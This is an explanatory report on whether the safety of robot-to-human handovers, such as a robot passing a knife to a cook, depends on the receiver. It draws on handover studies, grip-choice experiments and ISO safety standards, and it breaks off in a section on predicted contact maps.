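# Robot-to-human handovers: whether safety depends on the person receiving the object

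## What happens in a handover, and who does what

In a robot-to-human handover, a robot passes an object directly from its gripper to a person's hand. Robotics researchers study handovers because an assistant robot would do them many times a day, for example when passing instruments to a surgeon or a spanner to a mechanic lying under a car.

For example, a cook might ask a robot for a kitchen knife. The robot picks it up by the blade, carries it across the worktop, holds out the handle and, a moment later, opens its gripper. The usual advice is to grip sharp objects by the blade because people prefer to take them by the handle, as *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) points out. Could someone who saw only the robot's movements tell whether the action was safe?

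Safety in a handover surely depends in part on the person receiving the object. A robot arm that whips a knife round at head height is dangerous whatever the cook is thinking. But even if the robot moves exactly as it would in a successful handover, the knife can fall because of what the cook does. If a pan boils over and the cook turns towards it, a knuckle may brush the handle, and the gripper will open as usual and drop the knife. How much safety depends on the cook probably differs from one of the robot's choices to the next (how to hold the knife, when to approach, when to let go), so it makes sense to start with who does what, and when.

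### The two phases

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the robotics literature, divides a handover into preparation and physical exchange. The exchange begins when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely.

Either the receiver or the giver can start the preparation. A cook may ask for a knife, which is a request for an object, or a chef may hold out a spoon and expect the sous-chef to stir the sauce, which is a request for a task. The giver grasps the object, carries it and offers it in a particular position and orientation, called the presentation pose. Throughout, the giver tracks where the receiver's hand is and whether the receiver looks ready. The receiver does less at this stage, but usually starts reaching before the object arrives and chooses where to grasp it based on what they will do with it next.

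During the exchange both partners hold the object, and the receiver's grip tightens as the giver's loosens. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers*, had 13 pairs of people pass a baton containing force sensors 8,672 times. With the ordinary 0.8 kg baton, the average time from first touch to full release was between 0.40 and 0.58 seconds, depending on the pair. Adding a kilogram lengthened this time for every pair, but the increase was statistically significant for only nine. When the giver closed their eyes, the time increased for twelve pairs, significantly for ten. Khanna and colleagues compare a giver with closed eyes to a robot that has no camera and must rely on force alone.

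The giver can make two errors in that half second. A false release is letting go before the receiver has a firm grasp, one that can carry the object and resist a small disturbance. A false hold is hanging on when the receiver has a firm grasp and is trying to take the object. In handovers between people, the giver tends to guard the object while the receiver sets the timing of the transfer.

The partners also have different goals. The giver's job ends with the release, but the receiver wants the knife in order to cut something, and this later use affects the earlier steps. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) therefore adds a final phase in which the receiver uses the object or puts it down. It also requires both partners to be active, so it doesn't count cases where one person simply pulls an object out of another's hand.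 A robot that clamps the knife until the cook tugs hard enough would be a borderline case.

Kopnarski and colleagues found only ten eligible studies of human pairs, with 189 participants, nearly all of them young adults. In five of the studies, the experimenter acted as the receiver. So the human evidence that robot designers draw on is mostly about givers, and Kopnarski and colleagues identify the receiver's planning as a research gap.

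### Joint action

Psychologists class a handover as a joint action, in which two or more people coordinate in space and time to change something around them. Each has to predict what the other is about to do, when, and where. A cook working with a robot, for example, has to see that it is about to hand over a knife rather than put it down on the board, and judge where the handle will stop. Each partner then compares the prediction with what happens and adjusts.

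Receivers appear to adjust their grip to an object's weight before they feel it. In *Unveiling the invisible* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and colleagues, 2024), 20 pairs of people sat at a table and passed objects that weighed 400, 700 or 1,000 grams. The weights were hidden in a closed base and changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so nobody could tell the weight by looking at the object. The study measured how fast each person's grip force rose at its first peak, which reflects the weight the person expects before feeling it. For givers, this rate stayed at about 104 newtons per second for all three weights. For receivers, it rose from 78 for the lightest object to 85 for the middle one, and was higher again for the heaviest. Receivers probably judged the weight by watching the giver lift the object, since people take longer to get a heavy object off the table and then raise it more slowly.

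Nobody in that experiment took anything from a robot, but the result suggests a problem for robot handovers. Receivers seem to use lifting speed as a cue to an object's weight without noticing, and a robot arm that lifts a light knife and a heavy cleaver at the same speed removes that cue.

Human givers also anticipate the receiver's grasp. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018) found in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* that givers who can see the receiver's hand begin to release at the moment of contact, however fast the hand is coming, and loosen their grip faster when the reach is faster. They prepare the release before they feel anything. A robot that waits for a force signal before deciding to release behaves differently from the givers that receivers are used to.

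### What the robot works with

Recent experiments use fairly similar hardware. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) used a jointed arm with a two-finger gripper, a force-torque sensor between the arm and the gripper, and a depth camera above the workspace.

Software moves the gripper to a given pose by calculating the joint angles that would put it there. Sometimes no such angles exist, because an arm cannot reach every point from every direction. The gripper is a pair of parallel fingers that close from opposite sides. Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, used one that opens to 85 millimetres, so it cannot grip an object across a part wider than that. A more important limit here is that Li and colleagues' gripper cannot adjust its squeeze in real time, so it either holds or opens, whereas a person eases off over half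 a second.

A depth camera records the distance and colour of each point in an image. Hand-pose estimation software finds the receiver's hand in these images, and more complete versions also work out how the wrist and fingers are bent. Li and colleagues needed only the hand's rough position, whereas the system in *Intent-Handover* (2026) infers from speech and camera images how the person will want to grasp the object, then lines the object up with the receiving hand. Cameras are most useful before contact, because the hand and object hide each other once the fingers close around a handle.

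From then on the robot depends mainly on force. The wrist sensor measures force along three axes and torque about each of them. Software subtracts the effects of gravity and the arm's own motion, leaving roughly the force and torque that the person's hand applies to the object. This reading is only a total, so a small upward force may come from a cook lifting the knife or from the back of a hand bumping it from below. Fingertip touch sensors give more local information because they measure at the contact itself. Ortenzi and colleagues describe one project that used touch signals from a robot hand to recognise disturbances, and another that trained software to distinguish pulls, pushes, accidental bumps and steady holds.

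None of these instruments measures whether the cook is paying attention or what the knife is for. The robot has to infer such things from speech or from signs like the direction of the cook's head, or else its designer has to assume them.

### Physical safety, perceived safety, comfort and success

*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad et al., 2023) divides safety around robots into physical safety and perceived safety, and says that roboticists have neglected perceived safety. Handover experiments also report comfort and task success, and these four are easy to confuse.

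Physical safety is the absence of injury, or of contact or force above a stated limit. Ortenzi and colleagues' idea of handover safety also includes the object and the robot. Engineers measure the force and pressure of a contact and compare them with limits, which have been published for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 2025 edition of the main international standard incorporated an earlier specification with limits on force, pressure and speed. The tolerable force depends on the part of the body and the area of contact, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that designers of collaborative robots avoid sharp edges to keep local pressure down. Much of that benefit is lost when the robot is holding a sharp object such as a knife.

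Simulation studies usually use a simpler measure, which is whether the robot touched the hand. Zhang and colleagues' safety criterion fails a trial if the arm or gripper overlaps with a model of the receiver's hand. Their motion planner checks beforehand for collisions between the held object and the hand, but the safety criterion leaves the object out, so the safety figure does not count contacts with the blade.

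Perceived safety is how safe the receiver says they felt. It can be poor even when physical safety is perfect. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* gives the example of a robot that drives fast at someone and swerves just before the collision, causing a good deal of stress without touching them. Researchers mostly measure perceived safety with questionnaires. The survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) lists three other methods: physiological signals, observed behaviour, and devices that people use to report their feelings directly. According to *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, the behavioural measures include the distance people keep from the robot and how often they step in when it makes a risky decision. The same review found that most questions about safety appear in questionnaires about trust,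 and that many studies measure safety and anxiety together through heart and skin signals. These signals are weaker evidence of perceived safety than they may seem, because a racing pulse has many possible causes.

People also judge the same robot differently, so *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) adds a personal parameter to a conventional safety measure based on distance and speed. In its simulated rescue, participants who played the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure, a change that an observer watching only the robot could not have detected.

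Comfort in a handover is mostly physical ease, meaning how far the receiver has to reach and how much they have to turn their wrist. Researchers measure it by asking for ratings or recording muscle activity. Comfort is not clearly separate from perceived safety, and the navigation review treats comfort ratings as a way of measuring psychological safety.

Task success means that the object arrived, but studies test this differently. Li and colleagues counted a handover as successful if the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release. Three experts judged this from video by majority vote, without knowing which method the robot was using. Zhang and colleagues' simulated trials succeed only if they pass every check, including one for hand contact, so their success figures partly measure physical safety.

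Zhang and colleagues compared four methods of planning the robot's grip and presentation pose, first in simulation and then on a real arm with 30 people. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Planning method | Success, simulated | Trials failed for hand contact, simulated | Success, real robot | Comfort | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 6.3% | 73.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
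| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 3.6% | 56.7% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 6.6% | 63.3% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 10.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Contact-Handover had the fewest simulated hand contacts, but people rated it the least safe. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between geometric and perceived safety. That is probably right, but conditions also differed between the simulation and the real robot. In simulation, each method received exact models of the object and the hand. On the real robot, sensor noise led Contact-Handover to cover part of the area the receiver needed, and objects slipped. Some of the gap therefore arose because the method performed worse on real hardware and people noticed. The ratings for comfort and perceived safety also put the four methods in the same order and never differ by more than 0.3, so it is hard to tell whether participants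 judged the two separately.

Questionnaires alone can also fail to show a designer that a handover method is unreliable. Li and colleagues' method ended in a firm grasp in 97.5% of trials, against 67.5% for a crude rule that opened the gripper once the force passed one newton. Yet participants rated the crude rule slightly better on perceived workload (28.9 against 34.6, where lower is better) and usability (67.9 against 63.5). Li and colleagues regard these scores as comparable, which seems fair with 12 participants.

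### How uneven the experiments were in 2020

Ortenzi and colleagues also tabulated the experiments done with real robots up to then. The vast majority used a single class of object, most often cylindrical objects such as bottles, followed by boxes. The handover location was usually fixed or planned in advance, and far fewer robots adjusted it to the person during the handover. Researchers had studied the preparation more than the physical exchange, and most robot givers simply let go when they detected a pull. Very few experiments gave the receiver a task to do with the object afterwards.

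Some of this has since changed. Li and colleagues used 30 kinds of object and steered the gripper towards the receiver's hand. Zhang and colleagues used 16 and varied the hand's position between trials, although the simulated hand stays still during each trial. Studies have been slower to include the task the receiver does with the object afterwards. Li and colleagues' trials ended when the robot let go or the participant gave up, so their success rate shows whether a cook would have had hold of the knife, but not whether the cook could have started cutting without turning it round first.

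## Writing down what counts as safe

Ortenzi and colleagues' working definition of safety requires a robot giver to approach without hitting the person, orient the object suitably, and release it safely once the person has grasped it. Suitable orientation includes pointing a knife's tip away from the person and offering a cup of hot coffee by its handle, without spilling the coffee on the way.

Most people would accept this definition, but an engineer could not yet test a robot against it. "Away" means away from the person, so checking where the knife's tip points requires knowing where the person is standing. The robot's movements don't determine whether the person has grasped the object, because that depends on the person's hand. Spilling is easier to check, since an observer could watch the cup even with nobody there to receive it.

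### Sorting the conditions

The table sorts the conditions by how much an observer would have to know to check them. Each row requires the knowledge needed for the row above, plus something more.

| What the observer must know | Conditions they can then check |
|---|---|
| The robot and the object | The arm stays below a speed limit. It cannot push harder than a set force. The object does not slip in the gripper, and a cup stays level. |
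| The receiver's hand and body | The robot does not hit the person. The blade points away from them. Any contact is gentle enough for the part of the body it lands on. |
| The receiver's grip and attention | The gripper opens only when the receiver has a firm grasp, and does not hang on when they have one and are pulling. The receiver has noticed the object coming. |
| The receiver's purpose and expectations | The receiver need not turn a sharp or hot object round before using it. The robot moves and lets go when they expect it to. The object is one this person can safely have. |

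Ortenzi and colleagues' definition mostly concerns the first three rows. The last row is more debatable, because a receiver's purpose usually affects whether the handover was useful rather than whether anyone got hurt. It affects safety when the cook has to turn a knife around in one hand to reach the handle. Expectations can also have physical effects, since a startled person may jerk their arm into the blade.

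An engineer can move a condition up the table by rewording it. For example, checking that the robot does not hit the person requires knowing where the person is, but checking that the arm never exceeds a certain speed requires measuring only the arm. The speed condition is far easier to check, but it isn't equivalent, because a slow arm can still nudge someone. Much of safety engineering consists of replacing conditions in this way, which works only if the new condition protects everyone the old one did.

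### A test for judging the robot alone

We can state the question exactly using notation made up for this report. Let *t* stand for everything the robot does in one handover, including its grip, path and speed, and when its gripper opens. Let *h* stand for the receiver, including their hand position, grip, attention, purpose and expectations. Let S(*t*, *h*) equal 1 if behaviour *t* is safe with receiver *h*, and 0 if not. The designer also has to specify who may receive objects from the robot, which we call the permitted set, H.

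An observer can judge *t* from the robot alone only if S(*t*, *h*) is the same for every *h* in H. Suppose the behaviour is safe with one permitted receiver and unsafe with another. An observer who sees only the robot sees the same thing both times and must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of the two cases. One such pair of receivers is enough to show that a safety condition is receiver-dependent, meaning that its truth can change when the receiver changes and the robot's behaviour does not.

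Safety is a matter of degree, so S = 1 is best read as "the risk of injury is acceptably low". A more serious complication is that good robots react to people, so *t* will usually differ from one receiver to the next. The test compares only receivers with whom the robot does exactly the same thing. Such pairs occur whenever the robot's sensors cannot distinguish two receivers, for example when a touch and a grasp produce the same force reading. Better sensors make these pairs rarer and the robot safer, but the observer still has to consider the receiver, because whether it was right to open the gripper at that moment depends on what the hand was doing.

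In the knife example, the robot stops with the handle in front of the cook's chest and opens its gripper when it senses a slight upward force. This is safe if the cook's fingers are round the handle, but not if the cook is distracted and only brushes it with a knuckle. If the cook is leaning over the worktop, the arm may pass through the space where their face is. So whether the same robot behaviour is safe can depend on the position of the receiver's body as well as their grip and attention.

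With a hot drink, safety also depends on what the receiver expects. Suppose the robot offers a mug with the handle to the receiver's right and lets go once they have lifted it slightly. Someone with a steady right hand is fine. Someone with their right arm in a sling has to reach across with the left, and may take the mug by its hot side. A third person grasps the handle firmly but takes a large gulp instead of a sip, only because they think the mug contains cold water.

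Whether an observer can judge a handover's safety from the robot alone always depends on which receivers are permitted. Suppose a robot with a gently moving arm hands over a soft toy, and only adults are permitted to receive it. If the robot lets go too early, the toy falls harmlessly to the floor, so S is 1 whether the receiver is strong or weak, attentive or asleep. An observer can therefore judge this handover from the robot alone. But if the designer adds babies to the permitted set and the toy has a loose button eye, the same behaviour is unsafe with some receivers, and the observer also needs to know who is receiving the toy.

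### The case for judging the robot alone

A receiver's grip and attention are hard to detect, so the robot often has to estimate them. A limit on the arm's speed or force still works when those estimates are wrong, and an inspector can measure it before the robot is used with people.

Engineers intend such limits to protect people however they behave. According to *Standardizing Collaborative Robots*, a central idea of the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 is that incidental contact between a robot and a person must not cause pain or injury. The specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp part of the body against something else, from transient contact, in which the body part is free to recoil.

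Some of this work began with Germany's accident insurers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that nobody can rule out collisions when people and robots work together, so the effects on the body had to be limited. Earlier German recommendations took their values by analogy from existing limits for closing edges. DGUV advises that the mechanical strain on the body stays low as long as a robot stays within the values.

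Speed limits are simpler still. According to IBF Solutions, the current industrial standard has a reduced-speed function that caps speed at 250 millimetres per second or less. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, recommend at most 0.5 metres per second near people, roughly half an adult's strolling pace. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) introduces them with a handover, in which a humanoid takes a cup of water from a table, walks two metres and gives it to someone sitting down. The targets it reports include success rates of at least 90% for one-armed grasps of rigid objects and 85% for grasps of fragile or easily deformed ones. A laboratory could measure all of these without anyone there to receive the object.

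Worst-case design extends the idea beyond contact limits. Instead of asking whether *t* is safe with this receiver, the designer asks whether it is safe with the most vulnerable or least cooperative receiver in the permitted set. In the notation above, this is

W(*t*) = the smallest value of S(*t*, *h*) over all *h* in H.

Once H is settled, W depends only on the robot. If W(*t*) = 1, the behaviour is safe with every permitted receiver, so no one needs to know which of them is taking the object. The drawback is that W(*t*) = 0 for many behaviours that would be safe with nearly everyone. Designers of guard rails and childproof caps accept this drawback, and it is often reasonable to accept it for a robot's approach too. When a slow, padded arm brings a soft toy, the receiver waits longer, but it doesn't matter much whether they are looking.

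### Blades, spills and letting go

Contact limits protect people much less when the robot is holding a knife. Suppose the robot presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Over a square centimetre of padded arm, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. Over one centimetre of a knife edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces a pressure of 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. A pressure limit could in principle apply to the blade, but it would rule out practically any contact. Moving slowly doesn't help much either, since at 250 millimetres per second the edge still moves 12 centimetres in half a second.

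The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2017) gives the example of a robot moving razor-sharp sheets of metal close to people, and concludes that such a system is unsuitable for collaborative operation even if the arm is a "collaborative" type. Read strictly, that would rule out handing anyone a bare kitchen knife. Contact limits also don't cover spills, because hot coffee can scald someone without the robot touching them.

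A designer who plans for the worst case can still change the object. ISO's 2016 specification ranks eliminating a hazard, or substituting something less hazardous, ahead of protective measures such as limiting speed, and ranks training and protective equipment last. Putting a sheath on the knife or a lid on the mug makes handing it over more like handing over the soft toy. This is probably the best option where it works, though a surgeon won't want to unwrap a scalpel during an operation.

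A safe release is harder to define. Suppose the receiver's hand has reached the handle of an unsheathed knife, and the robot must either open its gripper or keep it shut.

| Robot's action | Receiver is touching the handle without gripping it | Receiver has a firm grasp and is pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the gripper | Unsafe: the knife falls | Safe |
| Keeps the gripper shut | Safe | Unsafe if it goes on: the receiver pulls harder and the knife may come free suddenly |

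Each row contains an unsafe outcome, so W = 0 for both actions. If the permitted set includes both receivers, a robot that chooses an action without considering who the receiver is cannot be safe with both.

The bottom-right entry is the weakest. A short false hold usually gives the receiver no more than a tug, so a cautious designer will tend to make the robot hold on. But Ortenzi and colleagues list pulling the partner along with the object, as well as dropping it, among the highly unsafe results of bad timing. Even a short hold could do harm if the object is a brimming mug or the receiver is frail.

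It also means that a handover has no safe default. In most tasks, a robot's fallback is to stop. ISO's 2016 specification lists stopping as one way to bring a hazard to a safe state, and it requires a protective stop after any failure detected in the safety-related control system. The robot may then restart only by a deliberate action with the operator outside the shared workspace. But if a stop halfway through a handover leaves the gripper shut, the result is the case in the second row of the table. The cook and the stopped robot are both holding the knife, and the cook has to let go and step away before the robot can restart.

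There are two ways around this. The robot can put the object down on a table, which Ortenzi and colleagues class as an indirect handover. The receiver then chooses when and how to pick it up, so safety doesn't depend on their grip when the gripper opens. But this takes more effort from the receiver and is little use to a mechanic lying under a car. Alternatively, the designer can narrow the permitted set, for instance to trained staff who always take a full grip before pulling. In theory, safety can then be judged from the robot alone, but that judgement relies on a claim about how the staff behave, which someone has to check by watching them.

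### What the safety standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished application that a company called the integrator builds around the robot. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes an identical text as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

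The 2025 edition assesses the application rather than the robot. BSI's text no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", and it states that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the machinery, the task program and the workpiece (the object in the gripper). The introduction notes that similar applications can carry different risks, and contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of tissues. An integrator who has validated an arm for handing over tissues therefore hasn't validated it for hot bolts or knives.

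The new edition absorbed most of the 2016 specification, and Roberta Nelson Shea's slides on that specification already defined collaborative operation by the task and the space, and "not the robot alone". Manufacturing Dive expects the change to affect how companies design, certify and market these machines, many of which they have sold for years as "cobots".

The new edition keeps numerical limits, but they differ in standing. The annex on how far a robot must stay from people is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. The annex with limits for quasi-static and transient contact is informative, which in ISO's usage means guidance. The contact limits in the 2016 specification were also labelled informative, with a warning that the values would probably evolve. Falling objects are a separate hazard, for which BSI's text refers readers to the requirements for end-effectors, such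 as grippers.

The second part covers hazards under intended use and under specified conditions of misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. The first part has a matching clause, reproduced by ANSI, about misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. ISO's 2016 specification is more concrete about people. The designer has to consider operators' stress, fatigue, lack of concentration, reflexes and training, as well as their errors or misuse, whether intentional or not. The hazards to identify include sharp edges, loss of the workpiece and temperature.

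By that list, the cook who turns towards a boiling pan is hardly misusing the robot, because a lapse of concentration is something the designer should plan for. Under the standards, then, safety already depends partly on the receiver. But they deal with receivers as a group, in advance. A risk assessment can require an integrator to plan for distracted cooks, perhaps by adding a sensor to the handle. The robot still has to detect during the handover whether this cook is distracted.

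ISO's industrial standard also has a narrow scope. It is written for workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public is excluded or has restricted access. It excludes medical uses, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, along with loads such as acids and molten metal. It could cover a handover to a mechanic in a garage, but not to a surgeon or someone cooking at home.

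For the home cook, the relevant document is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers robots that serve people "irrespective of age or capability". Almost anyone may therefore receive the object, and a designer planning for the worst case needs to know what the most fragile person can bear. According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed at the time, so a designer could state the worst-case condition but would have had no agreed number to put in it. The standard left fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women to possible future editions.

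The replacement standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that it covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods that would address the complexities of human-robot collaboration. If Lee is right, people who build handover robots for the home will have to choose their own tests for some time yet. ISO has also begun a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), which was still a working draft in April. It repeats the distinction between robots for workplaces closed to the public and robots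 for people of any age or ability.

### Physical and semantic safety

Even a complete set of contact limits would not stop a robot from handing peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on robots that accept open-ended instructions, gives this example and that of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. In both cases the robot could approach slowly, present the food neatly and let go at the right moment.

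Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, such as collisions, drops and excessive forces. Engineers have developed mathematical methods for this over decades. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what things mean, for instance that people eat blueberries and that heaters get hot. No one can list all these constraints in advance, and even defining a set of states that captures them is very hard.

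They argue that the two kinds of safety form a spectrum, since a semantic mistake causes physical harm, and avoiding a physical accident can require understanding the scene. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context, and more time passes between the robot's mistake and the harm. An arm that hits a hand does damage at once, and an observer can predict it from geometry. With the peanuts, the observer would need to know the person's medical history, and the reaction comes after the handover. They consider it an open question whether one set of methods could cover the whole range.

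The spectrum helps correct the habit of treating safety as collision avoidance, which seems common. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work concentrated on physical safety. But the release of a knife doesn't fit well on the spectrum, because harm that depends on context is often delayed. Whether the release is safe depends heavily on what the receiver's fingers are doing, yet the harm is almost immediate, since an object dropped from one metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds.

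A safety condition can also depend on the receiver without being semantic. The receiver's grip is a physical state, so an engineer could write "gripper open, receiver's grip too weak to carry the object" into the unsafe set without any appeal to meaning, although the grip is hard to measure. No force sensor or camera will reveal the allergy during the transfer, so the robot needs that information beforehand or has to ask. A builder therefore needs better sensing at the handle to deal with grip, but needs information about the person before the robot picks anything up to deal with the allergy.

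Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can feel unsafe simply because its user could not predict how it would respond. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) make predictability a condition of using a robot at all. This is a demanding condition, because a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. They imagine a care home where robots hand cups of coffee to frail residents. A resident who has learned to distrust the robot's timing may snatch at the cup or hesitate. Either reaction changes the resident's grip and attention, which affect the safety of the next handover even if the robot moves faultlessly.

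## Choosing the grip and the orientation of the object

A robot's grip on a knife limits how a cook can take it, because the cook can't hold any part that the gripper covers. Suppose the handle is 12 centimetres long and the cook's palm is 9 centimetres wide. A gripper finger 2 centimetres wide, closed on the middle of the handle, leaves 5 centimetres on either side. The cook then has to pinch the end of the handle or grab the blade.

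The robot can correct a knife's orientation right up to the handover by turning its wrist. A bad grip is harder to correct, because a robot with one arm usually has to put the knife down and pick it up again. If the right grip depends on what the cook is about to do, the robot needs that information before it picks up the knife.

### Why the handle goes towards the person

Offering a knife handle-first is partly a physical precaution. It keeps the cook's fingers away from the edge and saves the cook from having to turn the knife around before cutting.

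Passing an object handle first is also a social convention. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* treats taking sharp objects by the handle as a social preference, and people pass each other harmless spoons the same way. The convention itself probably affects safety, because people reach for where they expect the handle to be. If a robot breaks the convention, a cook who reaches without looking may grab the blade.

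Robotics researchers usually discuss handles in terms of affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that an object or place offers. In robotics, the term often means a part of an object and what that part is for, such as a knife's handle for grasping and its blade for cutting. A robot using this definition can find the handle with a camera and point it at whoever is there. *On the choice of grasp type and location* (Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the design researcher Donald Norman's later version, an affordance also depends on the person's abilities, goals and past experience. A robot using Norman's version also has to consider who is receiving the object, since a mug's handle is little use to someone with a bandaged hand.

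### How people choose a grip for someone else

Cini and colleagues tested whether human givers take the receiver's next task into account. Seventeen pairs of people passed each other 17 objects, including a key, a screwdriver, a full glass and a toy monkey. The receiver had to either put the object on a box or use it.

When the receiver only had to put the key on the box, givers held it by the handle 84.3% of the time. When the receiver had to use the key, this fell to 5.9%. For the screwdriver, the figure fell from 60.8% to 21.6%. Whether a grip on the key was good depended on what the receiver was about to do, so an observer could not have judged it from the giver's hand alone.

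Givers also changed their grip. They used the palm in 42.2% of grips when they picked up objects to use themselves, but in only 18.9% when they passed the same objects to someone else to use. A fingertip grip covers less of the object, so it leaves the receiver more choice of where to hold it.

These effects may be larger than in everyday life. Receivers in the experiment were not allowed to shift the object within the hand or use their other hand, so a thoughtless grip by the giver would have caused more trouble than usual. The objects also did not include a knife. Givers stopped leaving the key's handle free when the receiver didn't need it, but I expect they would still offer a knife handle-first, even to someone about to drop it in the sink, because the blade could cut that person too.

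Givers don't always know what receivers want. Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues (2023), in *Markerless Multimodal Human-Object-Human Handover Dataset with Large Object Count*, recorded people passing 136 kinds of object and collected comfort ratings from both giver and receiver. In *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover*, 32 people were combined into 96 pairs, and 204 objects were used. After each handover, both partners rated their comfort and said whether they agreed with the location, and the receiver then demonstrated the handover they would have preferred. The study is based on the expectation that the partners' preferences will sometimes differ, and examines how the ratings relate to the match between the giver's and receiver's orientations.

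Researchers often train robots on recordings of human givers. If a giver offered the scissors at an angle that the receiver disliked, a robot trained to copy the giver will repeat the mistake. The receiver's demonstration is a better example for the robot to copy.

### What a poor grip costs the receiver

The same research group then replaced the human giver with a robot. In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* (2020), Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues asked 22 people with little or no experience of robots to take a drill, a mug, a mustard bottle, a pair of scissors and a screwdriver from a robot and use each one as quickly as possible. In one condition, the robot used the most stable grip that planning software could find. In the other, it used a grip that the researchers had picked to leave the handle free. Each person received each object three times in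 each condition, for a total of 660 handovers.

People had to readjust the object before using it in 71% of trials with the stable grip, compared with 21% with the other grip. They also finished the task faster with the other grip for every object except the mustard bottle, which people can hold almost anywhere.

A planner that considers only stability tends to grip the part of the object that the receiver needs. For every object except the bottle, more than 73% of the grips it generated covered at least some of that part. This is unsurprising, since manufacturers make handles easy to grip.

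The drill and the mug show that grip and orientation can go wrong separately. In the stable condition, the drill's handle was free but faced the wrong way, while the mug's handle faced the right way but the gripper covered it. People could use each object without readjusting it in fewer than 10% of trials. Even when the robot offered the drill well, people readjusted it in 47% of trials. Ortenzi and colleagues think the handle was too high for some of them, so a pose that suits one receiver may not suit a shorter one.

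An awkward grip did not make people reach more slowly. They seem to have grabbed the object however they could and adjusted their hold afterwards, perhaps because they were in a hurry. In more than 60% of the scissors trials in the stable condition, people ended up using both hands to readjust their hold. If the scissors had been sharp, both hands would have been moving around the blades after the robot let go, and an observer who stopped watching at that point would have missed the most dangerous moment. But these scissors were 3D-printed and the questionnaire did not ask about safety, so the experiment directly shows only that a poor grip adds time and effort.

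In a later experiment, Ortenzi, Filipovica and colleagues (2022) found that when more of the handle was hidden, people took longer to plan and carry out their grasp and were less likely to take the tool by its handle. The earlier experiment found no delay, possibly because it timed only the reach. With a knife, the drop in handle grasps is more worrying than the delay, because a cook who doesn't take the handle has to take the blade.

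### Fixed rules based on the object's parts

The simplest way to choose a grip is to program the convention into the robot. *Optimizing Robot-to-Human Object Handovers using Vision-based Affordance Information* (Lehotský, Christensen and Chrysostomou, 2023) does this with two rules. The software labels each part of the object in a camera image with one of seven affordances, such as "grasp", "cut" or "contain". If it finds a handle, the robot grips another part and points the handle at the receiver. If the object is a cup, mug, bowl or bottle, the robot keeps it upright.

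To apply these rules, the robot needs to know nothing about the receiver except where they are standing. Lehotský and colleagues compared the rules with orientations averaged from eight people's handovers and with random orientations. Six participants each received a cup, a bowl, a mallet, a spoon and a spatula, and rated how appropriate the orientations were from 1 (best) to 5. The rules and the averaged orientations both scored 1.83, while the random orientations scored 3.5.

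The participants' ratings of how safe they felt hardly differed between the rules (1.83) and the random orientations (2). With six participants, that gap is equivalent to one person giving a score one point worse. None of the five objects could cut anyone, so the participants seem to have noticed when the robot broke a convention but not to have felt endangered. Ortenzi and colleagues describe an earlier preliminary study by Aleotti and colleagues (2014) in which people did feel safer when a robot turned the useful part of the object towards them. The comparison would be worth repeating with a knife.

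The rules are easy to inspect, which helps anyone who has to judge the robot. But they produce the same result whatever the receiver plans to do, whereas the people in Cini and colleagues' experiment took the receiver's plans into account.

### Predicted contact maps

An object's handle isn't always obvious, and people hold some objects in places a designer wouldn't think to list. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the software in *ContactHandover* on maps of where 50 people touched each of 27 household objects while using them. Given the shape of a new object, the software predicts which parts of its surface a person would touch.

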